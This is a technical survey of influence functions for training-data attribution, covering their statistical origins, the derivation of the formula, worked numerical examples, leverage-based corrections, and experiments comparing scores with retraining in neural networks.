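# What influence functions estimate, and whether they answer the question practitioners ask of them

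## What is an influence function, and what do people hope to learn from it?

An influence function is a formula from statistics that estimates how a fitted model would change if one of the observations used to fit it were given slightly more or less weight. Machine learning researchers use it for data attribution, the attempt to trace a trained model's behaviour back to particular items in its training data. The typical user wants to explain an output, such as a wrong diagnosis or a paragraph that looks copied, and suspects that some item of data is responsible. The user is therefore asking whether the model would have produced this output if that item had not been in its training data.

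### Basic terms

A training example is one item of the data a model learns from, such as an email marked as spam, a photograph labeled with the name of the animal in it, or a passage of text. The query is the input or output of the trained model that the user wants to explain. The model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how it responds to an input, connect the two. A small classifier has a few thousand parameters and a large language model has billions.

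Training sets the parameters by reducing a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on an example and low when it does well. A classifier that gives the label "dog" a probability of 0.99 has a low loss on a photograph of a dog. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes, so the gradient for a single training example shows which way training on that example would move the parameters. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, describes the curvature of that loss. The stronger the curvature, the less the parameters can change before the model gets noticeably worse on its training data. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017), which brought the method into deep learning, describes this as the resistance of the other training examples to the removal of one.

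Now delete one training example $z$ and train the model again on everything else. The query's loss will usually come out a little different, and the difference is the leave-one-out effect:

$$\Delta(z) = L(q, \hat\theta_{-z}) - L(q, \hat\theta)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $q$ is the query, $\hat\theta$ are the parameters of the original model, and $\hat\theta_{-z}$ are the parameters of the model trained without $z$. The value is positive if the model does worse on the query without $z$, which means the example was helpful, and negative if the model does better without it.

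Measuring this directly takes one retraining for every training example. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) used fairly small language models and scored about five million sentences of training text. Measuring each sentence's leave-one-out effect exactly would have required training five million more models.

An influence score replaces the retraining with a calculation on the model that already exists. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes this by giving each training example a weight that multiplies its loss. In ordinary training all the weights equal 1, and setting one of them to 0 removes that example. The leave-one-out effect compares the model at weight 1 with the model at weight 0. An influence function calculates only the initial rate at which the query's loss changes as the weight falls from 1, and assumes that this rate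 stays the same until the weight reaches 0. The initial rate depends on the gradient for the query, the gradient for the training example and the Hessian, all of which come from the one trained model.

Authors use different sign conventions. Koh and Liang's formula estimates how the loss changes when an example gains weight, so a helpful example has a negative score. If the score instead predicts how the loss changes when the example is removed, the sign is positive, matching the leave-one-out effect.

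### From robust statistics to neural networks

The idea goes back to statisticians who worried about bad data. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, estimated that data sets normally contain 5 to 10 per cent wrong values, and objected that a few such values could make the results of common methods, including the arithmetic mean, badly wrong. His central tool was the influence curve, which measures roughly how much an estimate changes when one more observation is added at a given value. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated the curve as essentially the first derivative of an estimator.

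A small data set that Hampel reanalysed illustrates the calculation. It contains ten measurements of how much more sleep one drug produced than another. Nine of the values lie between 0 and 2.4, and the tenth is 4.6. The mean is 1.58 with the 4.6 and 1.24 without it, so the leave-one-out effect on the mean is a drop of 0.34. The influence function for a mean is the observation minus the mean, here 3.02. Deleting one observation in ten removes a tenth of the total weight, so the predicted drop is a tenth of 3.02, or 0.30. The prediction is slightly too small because it is a linear approximation, and the mean changes nonlinearly as the observation's weight is reduced. The median is 1.3 with or without the 4.6. Hampel was looking for estimators like the median, on which any single observation can have only a limited effect.

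Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, instead wanted to show analysts which observations to re-examine. For each observation, he measured how far the fitted regression coefficients move when the analyst leaves it out, a quantity now called Cook's distance. The analyst doesn't have to refit the model each time, because in linear regression an exact formula gives the effect of every deletion from the single fit to the full data. The formula combines how badly the model fits the observation with how unusual its combination of explanatory variables is. In one of his examples, employment figures for 1947 to 1962, the year 1951 had the largest distance, followed by 1962. Cook noted that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War. The most obvious outlier, 1956, had much less influence.

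Cook and Weisberg (1980), in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, then based such diagnostics on an influence function, for groups of observations as well as single ones. But deleting an observation and slightly reducing its weight can lead to different conclusions about its influence. Cook (1986), in *Assessment of Local Influence*, plotted an example in which deleting either of two observations shifts a regression by the same amount, but modestly changing the weight of one shifts it far more than doing the same to the other. He also suspected that the influence curve, though valuable for designing robust estimators, hindered the search for influential observations. In machine learning, an influence score measures the effect of slightly changing a training example's weight and is used to estimate the effect of deleting that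 example.

Most of the early work dealt with tiny data sets. One of Cook and Weisberg's examples had 24 observations and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang's contribution was largely computational. They obtained scores from gradients and from products of the Hessian with a vector, which a computer can calculate without writing down the full Hessian. They also applied the method to single predictions, whereas Cook had mostly looked at the fitted model as a whole. By 2023, Roger Grosse, Juhan Bae and colleagues at Anthropic and the University of Toronto had computed scores for language models with up to 52 billion parameters (Rohit and Laird, 2024, *Importance of training data points*).

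### What users want to know

Users often want to know which training examples led a model to a particular prediction. Koh and Liang examined this for a classifier that distinguished dogs from fish. According to their scores, some of the training images that most helped the network recognise a particular fish were pictures of dogs. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) extended this use of influence functions to language tasks, as an alternative to heatmaps that highlight words in the input.

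Explaining a wrong prediction is a form of debugging. Koh and Liang built an example using the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients and a model that predicted who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom were readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who were not readmitted, so three of the remaining four were readmissions. The model then misclassified many of the children in the test set. A developer who sees only those mistakes wants to know which records caused them.

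Someone cleaning a data set wants to know which labels to check first. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, note that data sets have grown faster than people's ability to curate them, so nobody can review every item by hand. To simulate the problem, Koh and Liang took 4,147 emails and flipped a random tenth of the spam labels. The task has no separate query, so they scored each email against itself, which estimates how badly the model would do on that email if it had been trained without it. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) mentions that such a search might also find poisoned data, which an attacker has planted.

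A developer about to train a new model wants to know what data to train it on. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, should be judged by whether it helps with such decisions. But influence scores come from a training run that has already happened, and the paper accepts that the examples with the most influence on a past model need not be the ones to train on next.

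Users of a language model often want to know where it picked up a fact or a turn of phrase. Sindlinger and colleagues use facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and check whether the sentences with the highest scores are relevant to them. Rohit and Laird, following Grosse and colleagues, ask more broadly whether a given passage of output copies training text or combines material from many places in a new way.

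Finally, the people who supplied the data may ask how much of an output is due to their work, and what the developer owes them for it. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) considers paying suppliers in proportion to their data's influence on the model's outputs. As *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) observes, suppliers typically have no direct access to the model or its training details, so what they can learn depends largely on what the developer discloses. Payment also gives people a reason to manipulate their scores, and *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) notes that the literature rarely considers this.

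### Two ways a score can disappoint

Statisticians distinguish an estimator, the method that produces a number, from its estimand, the quantity the number is meant to approximate. An influence score can be a poor estimate of its estimand, and even an accurate score may not be an estimate of what the user needs to know.

The sleep data show both. The influence function estimated that the mean would drop by 0.30, and the true drop was 0.34. Recalculating the mean removes this estimation error. But an analyst who wanted to know whether the 4.6 was recorded incorrectly couldn't learn that even from the exact drop, because a correct reading of 4.6 would have moved the mean just as far.

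The mistake is easier to make with a large model. If the training data contains fifty copies of a news article and the model reproduces a sentence from it, deleting one copy would probably change almost nothing, since forty-nine remain. A score near zero for that copy would then be a good estimate of its leave-one-out effect, but a journalist would be wrong to take it as proof that the model learned the sentence elsewhere.

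*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) states formally that influence has no definite value until someone specifies the behaviour to measure, the change to the data, and the training process that follows (for example, full retraining or a local update to the existing model). Different specifications can rank the same examples differently even when every calculation is exact. Two methods that disagree may therefore both be accurate, because they estimate different quantities. A fair test compares a method with a reference that uses the same specification.

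Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, applied this kind of distinction to the mismatch between influence scores and retraining in neural networks. They traced the mismatch to five sources and call two of them errors. They call the other three gaps because each is a difference between the correct answers to two different questions.

What would help depends on the kind of failure. A better approximation of the Hessian can reduce an estimation error, but it does not help a photographer whose claim depends on whether an image generator copied a particular picture. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which develops attribution scores for such generators, warns that these scores alone establish neither copying nor a right to compensation.

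## When does the formula predict the effect of leaving an example out?

An influence score is a good estimate of the leave-one-out effect when the training loss has a single minimum, training has reached that minimum, and deleting one example moves the minimum only slightly. Linear and logistic regression can meet these conditions, so they show how accurate the formula is at its best. Even for these models, the formula has a systematic error, which is largest for the examples with the most leverage over the fit.

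### Deriving the formula

The derivation by Bae and colleagues starts from the average loss over the $N$ training examples:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i, \theta)$$

The trained parameters $\hat\theta$ minimise this average. To take an example $z$ out gradually, subtract a small multiple $\varepsilon$ of its loss:

$$Q(\theta, \varepsilon) = J(\theta) - \varepsilon L(z, \theta)$$

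At $\varepsilon = 0$ this downweighted objective is the ordinary training loss. At $\varepsilon = 1/N$ the term for $z$ cancels, leaving only the other $N-1$ examples. Their sum is still divided by $N$ rather than $N-1$, but that doesn't change where the minimum is.

The response function gives the best parameters for each value of $\varepsilon$:

$$r(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta Q(\theta, \varepsilon)$$

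The function $r$ runs from $r(0) = \hat\theta$, the original model, to $r(1/N) = \hat\theta_{-z}$, the model trained without $z$. It is well defined only if the objective has a single minimum for every $\varepsilon$ in this range. Bae and colleagues therefore assume that the objective is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward in every direction by at least some fixed amount. If there were several equally good minima, retraining without $z$ could end at any of them, so $\hat\theta_{-z}$ would not be a single model.

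At a minimum the gradient is zero, which gives the optimality condition:

$$\nabla J(r(\varepsilon)) - \varepsilon \nabla L(z, r(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

The derivation assumes that training has converged, so that the gradient of the training objective is zero at the user's parameters when $\varepsilon = 0$. If training stopped early, further training would change the parameters even without deleting the example, and a comparison with a fully retrained model would mix that change with the effect of the deletion.

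The next step is to differentiate the condition with respect to $\varepsilon$:

$$\left[\nabla^2 J(r(\varepsilon)) - \varepsilon \nabla^2 L(z, r(\varepsilon))\right] r'(\varepsilon) = \nabla L(z, r(\varepsilon))$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$ the bracket is just the Hessian $H$ of the training loss at $\hat\theta$, so

$$r'(0) = H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

This step requires an invertible Hessian. If the loss is twice continuously differentiable and $H$ has an inverse, the implicit function theorem, a standard result of calculus, guarantees that the response function exists near $\varepsilon = 0$ and has a derivative there. If the loss is flat in some direction, $H$ has no inverse and the data do not determine how far the parameters should move that way. (The usual remedy in neural networks is damping, which adds a positive constant to the diagonal of the matrix.)

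Reducing the weight on $z$ moves the parameters towards values with higher loss on $z$, and they move furthest in directions where the training loss has low curvature.

Extending this initial slope in a straight line to $\varepsilon = 1/N$ gives the predicted parameters:

$$\hat\theta_{-z} \approx \hat\theta + \frac{1}{N} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

This is accurate if the slope hardly changes between $0$ and $1/N$, which is the small-perturbation assumption. The bracket above shows why the slope can change. As $\varepsilon$ grows, the curvature loses $z$'s contribution, and every term is evaluated at parameters that have moved.

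Finally, the chain rule converts the change in the parameters into a change in the query's loss:

$$L(q, \hat\theta_{-z}) - L(q, \hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N} \nabla L(q, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

The right-hand side is the influence score, which contains a second straight-line approximation, of the query's loss. The factor $1/N$ is the same for every training example, so it scales the scores without changing their order, and Sindlinger and colleagues omit it.

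### An example with four numbers

Suppose the training data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the model is a single number $\theta$. The loss on a number $x$ is half the squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}(x - \theta)^2$. The mean minimises the average loss, so the fitted $\theta$ is 4. Without the 10, the mean is 2, so the true effect of leaving it out is a shift of $-2$.

The gradient of the loss on the 10 is $4 - 10 = -6$, and the Hessian is 1. The predicted shift is therefore $\tfrac{1}{4} \times (-6) = -1.5$, which puts the new fit at 2.5, whereas refitting without the 10 gives 2.

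The response function here is $r(\varepsilon) = (4 - 10\varepsilon)/(1 - \varepsilon)$, and its slope is $-6/(1-\varepsilon)^2$. The slope goes from $-6$ at the start to about $-10.7$ when the example is fully removed, but the formula uses $-6$ throughout. There is one minimum, the fit is exactly at it, and the Hessian is invertible, so the error in the predicted shift comes entirely from the size of the step, which is large because the example is a quarter of the data.

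A query at 2 has a loss of 2 under the old fit and 0 under the new one, so the leave-one-out effect is $-2$. The gradient of the query's loss at the old fit is $4 - 2 = 2$, and the influence score is $2 \times (-1.5) = -3$. Adding this score to the old loss gives $-1$, which is impossible for a squared error.

The prediction contains two errors with opposite effects. The linear approximation of the parameters makes the shift too small. With that error alone, the predicted change in the query's loss would be $-1.875$, because the loss at the predicted fit of 2.5 is 0.125. The linear approximation of the query's loss makes the improvement too large, because it uses the slope at 4 even though the loss flattens out on the way to 2. Correcting only the shift would make this prediction worse, changing it to $2 \times (-2) = -4$.

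The balance between the two errors depends on the query. The table gives the effect of deleting the 10 on three different queries.

| Query | Loss before | Loss after | Leave-one-out effect | Influence score | Score with the exact shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 18 | 32 | 14 | 9 | 12 |

Even with the exact shift, the straight-line approximation misses the true effect by 2 for every query, which is half the square of the shift. The model fits the query at 4 perfectly, so the gradient there is zero and every training example gets a score of zero, although deleting the 10 makes the model worse on that query. For the query at 10, which is the deleted example itself, both errors make the score too small, so it is 9 when the true effect is 14.

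Deleting one example from a large data set usually shifts the parameters by roughly $1/N$. The error from linearizing the query's loss scales with the square of that shift, so it mostly matters when the query's gradient is close to zero. A user can also avoid this error by computing the query's loss at the predicted parameters, but this requires running the query through a slightly different model for every training example.

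### Leverage

In least-squares regression, the error in the estimated parameter change can be corrected exactly. The model predicts a label $y$ from features $x$ as $x^\top\theta$. Let $A$ be the sum of $x_i x_i^\top$ over all training examples, which is the Hessian of the summed loss, and let $e = y - x^\top\hat\theta$ be the residual of the left-out example $(x, y)$. The influence function predicts that leaving this example out shifts the parameters by $-A^{-1}xe$.

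Deleting the example also removes $xx^\top$ from $A$. A Newton step takes this into account. It uses the slope and curvature of the loss on the remaining data to jump to where the minimum would be if that loss were exactly quadratic. In least squares the loss is quadratic, so one step gives the retrained parameters exactly, as Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) note in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates the inverse of a matrix after a change of this kind, turns the step into

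$$\hat\theta_{-z} - \hat\theta = -(A - xx^\top)^{-1} x e = \frac{-A^{-1} x e}{1 - h}, \qquad h = x^\top A^{-1} x$$

So the exact shift is the influence estimate divided by $1 - h$, where $h$ is the example's leverage. Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and equals how much the model's prediction for the example would move if the example's label moved by one unit. Examples with unusual features have high leverage.

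For a mean, every observation has leverage $1/N$. With four numbers, dividing the predicted shift of $-1.5$ by one minus the leverage, $0.75$, gives the true shift of $-2$. Hampel's sleep data has ten observations, so the divisor is $0.9$, and the predicted drop of $0.302$ becomes the true drop of $0.336$.

The formula underestimates the effect because an example with high leverage pulls the fit towards itself and so reduces its own residual. The 10 lies 6 above the fit that includes it but 8 above the fit that excludes it, and the formula uses the residual of 6.

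An extreme case is a least-squares spam filter with one coefficient per word and a word that occurs in only one email. That word's coefficient can take whatever value fits the email perfectly. The email then has a leverage of 1 and a residual of 0, so its influence score is zero for every query, although it alone determines the coefficient. Without the email, the data no longer determine the coefficient, so the assumption of a single minimum fails too.

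Differences in leverage can also make the formula rank examples in the wrong order. Suppose the formula predicts a shift of 1.0 for one example with a leverage of 0.05, and a shift of 0.5 in the same direction for another with a leverage of 0.8. The true shifts are about 1.05 and 2.5, so the second example has more than twice the effect of the first, although the formula predicts half. Leverage doesn't change the ranking if all the leverages are similar, as they are for a mean, but it can otherwise.

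If the data in a least-squares regression determine all the parameters, the leverages add up to the number of parameters, so the average leverage is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. With 10 parameters and 1,000 examples, the average is 0.01, and the estimate is typically off by about 1 per cent. With 500 parameters and the same 1,000 examples, the average is 0.5, and the true shift for a typical example is twice the estimate. The error could therefore seem unimportant in classical problems with many observations and few parameters.

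The general derivation contains the same omission. In Koh and Liang's version, the expression initially includes the curvature of the reweighted example. They then drop this curvature because it contributes only terms of order $\varepsilon^2$ and smaller.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of features into a probability $p$. Its loss is convex but not quadratic. Each example contributes $p(1-p)xx^\top$ to the Hessian, and $p$ depends on the parameters, so the curvature changes as they move and even a full Newton step is only approximate. Even so, in 1981 the statistician Daryl Pregibon found the Newton step remarkably accurate for predicting the effect of deleting a single example.

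Without regularisation, logistic regression isn't strongly convex. When the model is very confident, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero, so the loss becomes almost flat as the parameters grow. Rubinstein and Hopkins point out that earlier guarantees for influence functions required a minimum amount of curvature across all possible parameters. $L_2$ regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, supplies this curvature, but the penalties people use in practice are so small that the resulting error bounds are too loose to be informative. Rubinstein and Hopkins instead prove a bound that requires enough curvature only near the Newton step.

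They also work out how the errors grow for logistic regression on $n$ examples with $d$ Gaussian features, where $d$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$. When one random example is deleted, the Newton step differs from the retrained parameters by about $d/n^2$ and the influence function by about $d^{3/2}/n^2$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Retraining shifts the parameters by about $\sqrt{d}/n$, so the relative error of the influence function is about $d/n$, the same ratio as the average leverage in least squares. The relative error of the Newton step is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$.

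Koh and Liang tested the formula in a favourable case. They trained a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters and $L_2$ regularisation on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, and picked a test image that the model got wrong. They then took the 500 training images with the largest scores, positive or negative, deleted each in turn and retrained. The predicted and actual changes in the test image's loss matched closely, and they report that the pattern held more broadly. This shows that large scores were accurate, but because they tested only images with large scores, they could not have found one with a large effect and a small score, the kind of error that high leverage produces.

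Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, from regularised logistic regressions on a cancer data set and a diabetes data set. They measured how far each of their five sources of mismatch moved the model's outputs, and all five came to 0.000 on both data sets. One reason is that a strongly convex loss has the same minimum wherever training starts, so retraining from scratch leads to the same model as retraining from the existing one. Gaps this small are weaker evidence than they seem, since deleting a random example may barely change the outputs anyway. Checking whether the scores track differences between examples is a better test, and in their plot of individual deletions, the predicted changes in test loss did line up with those from retraining.

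The small-perturbation assumption can fail even when the formula's other assumptions hold. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* tested it with regularised logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The model's loss has a unique minimum that can be computed accurately, so the experiment isolates the effect of the size of the change in an example's weight. The paper increased the weight of one example at a time, found the new minimum with Newton's method, and compared the resulting ranking of examples with the ranking from influence scores. The two rankings agreed less as the change in weight grew.

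A convex loss isn't enough either if it isn't smooth. Koh and Liang trained a linear support vector machine to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7. Its hinge loss is zero for examples the model classifies with enough margin and rises in a straight line for the rest. The second derivative is zero on both sides of the kink, so the Hessian's only curvature comes from the regularisation. When an example is deleted and the parameters move, some of the other examples cross the kink, which limits how far the parameters go. The formula leaves this out, and it greatly overestimated the effects. Koh and Liang then recalculated the scores for the same trained model using a slightly rounded hinge. For the 100 most influential examples, the correlation between the new scores and the actual changes was 0.95.

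### Rescaling when there are many parameters

If leverage causes the underestimate, dividing by $1 - h$ should help in logistic regression too. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proposes this correction. For each training example it replaces the influence estimate with the Newton step for deleting that example. In logistic regression this amounts to dividing the predicted parameter shift by $1 - h$, where the leverage is now

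$$h = p(1-p)\, x^\top A^{-1} x$$

and $A$ is the Hessian of the summed loss. Computing $h$ takes one extra multiplication by the inverse Hessian per example, which added almost nothing to the running time in their experiments.

The experiments used logistic regressions trained on images, emails and sound recordings, mostly with features from an existing neural network. Several of these data sets have few examples relative to the number of parameters. One contains 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish with 2,048 features each, and another has 4,137 emails with 3,294 features. Most of the tests removed between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the training data at once, which also makes the effect harder to predict. The ordinary scores typically underestimated the effect of the removal, and the rescaled scores came much closer.

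Two further experiments support leverage as the explanation. In the first, Rubinstein and Hopkins trained on smaller and smaller samples from 40,000 film reviews, each with 512 features. The two kinds of score agreed when there were plenty of reviews. As the number of reviews fell towards the number of features, the ordinary scores got worse while the rescaled ones stayed mostly accurate. In the second, they varied the regularisation strength on the dog and fish pictures, and the ordinary scores were accurate only when regularisation was strong. Strong regularisation provides most of the curvature, so deleting an example changes the Hessian very little.

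The correction also helps to explain why influence scores often correlate well with the true effects while understating them. The divisor $1 - h$ is always less than 1, so the correction enlarges the predicted shift. If the leverages are similar, it enlarges all the shifts by about the same factor and keeps their order. On a data set of cats and dogs, however, the relation between ordinary scores and true effects depended on how the images to remove were chosen, and the scores ranked the groups of images in the wrong order.

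One of Rubinstein and Hopkins's tests resembles the search for wrong labels. They took a test image, such as a photograph of a car, added it to the training data with the label "truck", and trained the model. They then compared the scores with how much the model's output for that image would change if it were deleted from the training data. The ordinary scores tended to understate the change, and the rescaled scores were much closer. The image plays the same role as the 10 in the four-number example when the 10 is also the query. A wrongly labelled example can pull the model so far towards its label that it looks less harmful than it is, so someone who checks labels in order of their ordinary scores may reach it late.

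Rescaling still left visible errors on the sound recordings and on the smallest samples of film reviews. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested it only on logistic regression, and it still requires the inverse Hessian, which takes too much computation to find exactly for very large models. It also corrects only for the curvature lost when the example is removed. If training stopped early, or if the loss has many minima and retraining ends at a different one, dividing by $1 - h$ does not make the score predict the result of retraining.

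## How well do the scores match retraining in neural networks?

Neural networks usually violate several of the formula's assumptions at once. Their loss has many minima, training tends to stop before reaching one, and the Hessian often has zero or negative eigenvalues, meaning the loss is flat or curves downward in some directions. The derivation therefore doesn't guarantee that a score will be close to the leave-one-out effect, although it could be in practice. Researchers tested this by deleting training examples one at a time, retraining the network and comparing the results with the scores. They disagreed about how well the two matched, and later about whether the tests were sound.

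### A small network that passed

Koh and Liang tested a convolutional network on a tenth of the MNIST handwritten digits. They kept it to 2,616 parameters because they had to retrain it many times. After 500,000 training steps it had not converged, and the Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so they added damping of 0.01.

For the query they picked one test image that the network misclassified. They took the 100 training images with the largest scores, deleted each in turn and trained for another 30,000 steps. This was a warm start, which continues from the parameters of the already trained network. A cold start goes back to the original initialisation and repeats the whole training run. The Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual changes in the query's loss was 0.86. (Pearson correlation is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation.)

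The scores were clearly informative about this network, even though it did not meet the assumptions. But the network was tiny, and the images to test were chosen using the scores. The retraining was also only 6 per cent as long as the original run, so it measured the effect of briefly continuing to train a network without an image, which may differ from the effect of never training on that image.

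### Larger networks

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) tested whether this success extended to other networks. It also used warm starts, and reported both Pearson correlation and Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the examples.

The first experiments used Iris, a data set of 150 flowers, which is small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. Each network was trained for 60,000 steps and retrained for 7,500. The experiments compared scores with retraining for the top sixth of the training examples, using the test flower with the highest loss as the query. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units per layer lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it,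 and beyond five layers the formula became poor at predicting how far the parameters would move.

The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian grew as Basu and colleagues added layers to the network. They suggest that this stronger curvature makes the formula's linear approximation less accurate. Replacing the exact Hessian calculation with an approximation that takes less compute made only a small difference on the Iris dataset.

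They then returned to Koh and Liang's small network and tried several queries with high losses. With weight decay, the scores of the top 100 images often agreed well with retraining, but the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.92 to 0.38 depending on the query. Agreement was much worse for 100 images around the 30th percentile of the scores. Without weight decay, agreement was poor for both groups. The correlation began to fall once the weight decay penalty exceeded 0.01.

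The next tests used larger networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each network, Basu and colleagues chose two queries, the one with the highest loss and one with a median loss, and tested the 40 training images that scored highest for each query. Retraining again took 6 per cent of the original number of steps. The table gives the Spearman correlations, with the smaller networks at the top.

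| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, highest loss, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
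| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The small network did far better than ResNet-50, but many of the other differences are hard to interpret. With 40 examples, two unrelated rankings would produce a correlation beyond about ±0.31 one time in twenty, so the gap between 0.26 and 0.22 is too small to interpret. The effect of weight decay is also inconsistent. Removing it lowered the correlation for every network on MNIST, but raised it for both VGG networks and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

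The largest test used a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters and the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet. Basu and colleagues picked two queries at random, a kit fox and a gila monster, and deleted each query's 50 highest-scoring training images one at a time. After retraining for two more passes through the data, both kinds of correlation were below 0.15 for both queries.

They also trained the original network for two more passes without deleting anything. The loss fell by 0.679 on one query and rose by 0.066 on the other. If extra training had shifted the loss equally in all 50 runs, the correlation would not have changed. But the retraining results varied a lot, and Basu and colleagues doubted that deleting one image in 1.2 million could give a reliable reference.

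### Why weak regularisation could hurt

Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime*, give a mathematical reason why the formula can fail when regularisation is weak. They studied very wide two-layer networks trained with squared error and a penalty for moving away from the initial parameters. Such a network behaves almost like a linear model with fixed features, which makes it possible to calculate the effect of deleting a training example.

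In that analysis, weak regularisation causes the same underestimate as high leverage does in linear regression. A wide network with weak regularisation can fit a training example almost perfectly, so the example's score is close to zero even if the network would get the example badly wrong without training on it.

Zhang and Zhang's alternative calculation accounts for the deletion exactly. They compared it with retraining for networks with 10,000 to 80,000 hidden units and found Spearman correlations between 0.86 and 0.97, generally higher for wider networks. So width alone doesn't make the leave-one-out effect unpredictable. But their result covers a special kind of network and penalty, so it can't explain all of the low correlations in ResNets.

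### Rankings that change between training runs

Even if the scores match retraining for one network, they may not apply to another network trained on the same data. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained small convolutional networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and the letter A from B. The networks differed only in their initialisation, the order of the training data or the batch size (the number of examples in each training step). For each of 200 queries, they compared two networks' scores for the same training examples.

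The two rankings were almost unrelated: their average Spearman correlation never rose above 0.07, even though K and Søgaard computed the inverse Hessian exactly. Small changes in damping also altered the scores considerably. The top tenth of the examples was somewhat more stable. When only the initialisation changed, about 26 per cent of it overlapped, compared with the 10 per cent expected by chance.

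These correlations compare scores with other scores, so they don't measure whether the scores predict retraining. Basu and colleagues had found that agreement with warm-start retraining varied little across initialisations for the small convolutional network and LeNet. Both findings can be true, because a training image could affect one network and not another, and each network's scores could reflect that correctly. In fact, when K and Søgaard measured leave-one-out effects by retraining, the effects were nearly as unstable as the scores. Noise in the retraining results used as the reference is a separate problem.

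The instability still matters to someone who wants to remove harmful examples before training a new model, because the new network may not resemble the one that produced the scores. K and Søgaard tried averaging the scores over 20 networks. This made the other methods they tested more stable, but two such averages of influence-function scores were still uncorrelated. Even so, the averaged scores could distinguish a group of deliberately poisoned training images from clean ones on the digits, though not on the letters.

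Scores can also be unstable within a single network. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) showed that a change to the query image too small for a person to notice can reorder the ranking.

### The reply

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) argued that the tests might be causing the apparent failures. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth on the Spearman correlation. They attributed Basu and colleagues' earlier result to a lack of statistical rigour, since that paper had reported no statistical tests for the effect of size.

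But their experiment differed from the original in other ways. They deleted the 40 training flowers with the highest losses instead of those with the highest scores. They scored and retrained only the last layer of the network, a restriction that Basu and colleagues do not mention. With the earlier layers fixed, training the last layer of an ordinary classifier amounts to logistic regression, where the formula works much better. That could be why the size of the rest of the network mattered so little.

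The evidence on curvature is also unclear. Epifano and colleagues write in the text that the largest eigenvalue grew with network size, but in the figure caption that it did not differ between sizes.

On larger problems, they largely agreed with Basu and colleagues after running ten repetitions with a small fully connected network, LeNet and VGG13 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Only the small network on MNIST had a significant correlation, and the correlations fell sharply as the number of parameters grew.

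They had two objections to how such results are obtained. They argued that warm-start retraining may not be a valid substitute for training from scratch when the network is large. They also tracked the query's loss during retraining and found that it settled smoothly for a small Iris network but jumped abruptly for a network trained on MNIST. They took the jumps as a sign that the MNIST network had left its original minimum, in which case the formula's local approximation no longer applies.

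They also objected to Spearman correlation. In one Iris network, the predicted and actual changes in loss were close apart from their scale. In an MNIST network the two differed greatly, yet the absolute value of the Spearman correlation was about 0.85 in both. Spearman correlation can therefore make scores look better than they are, which is a good reason to look at the individual predictions as well. But this doesn't explain why the correlations for larger networks were so low.

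### How the design of a test affects the result

Whether the scores appear to work can depend on which training examples are tested. Top-scored examples tend to have larger effects, which are easier to distinguish from the noise of retraining. In a random sample, most effects may be so close to zero that their order is mostly due to chance.

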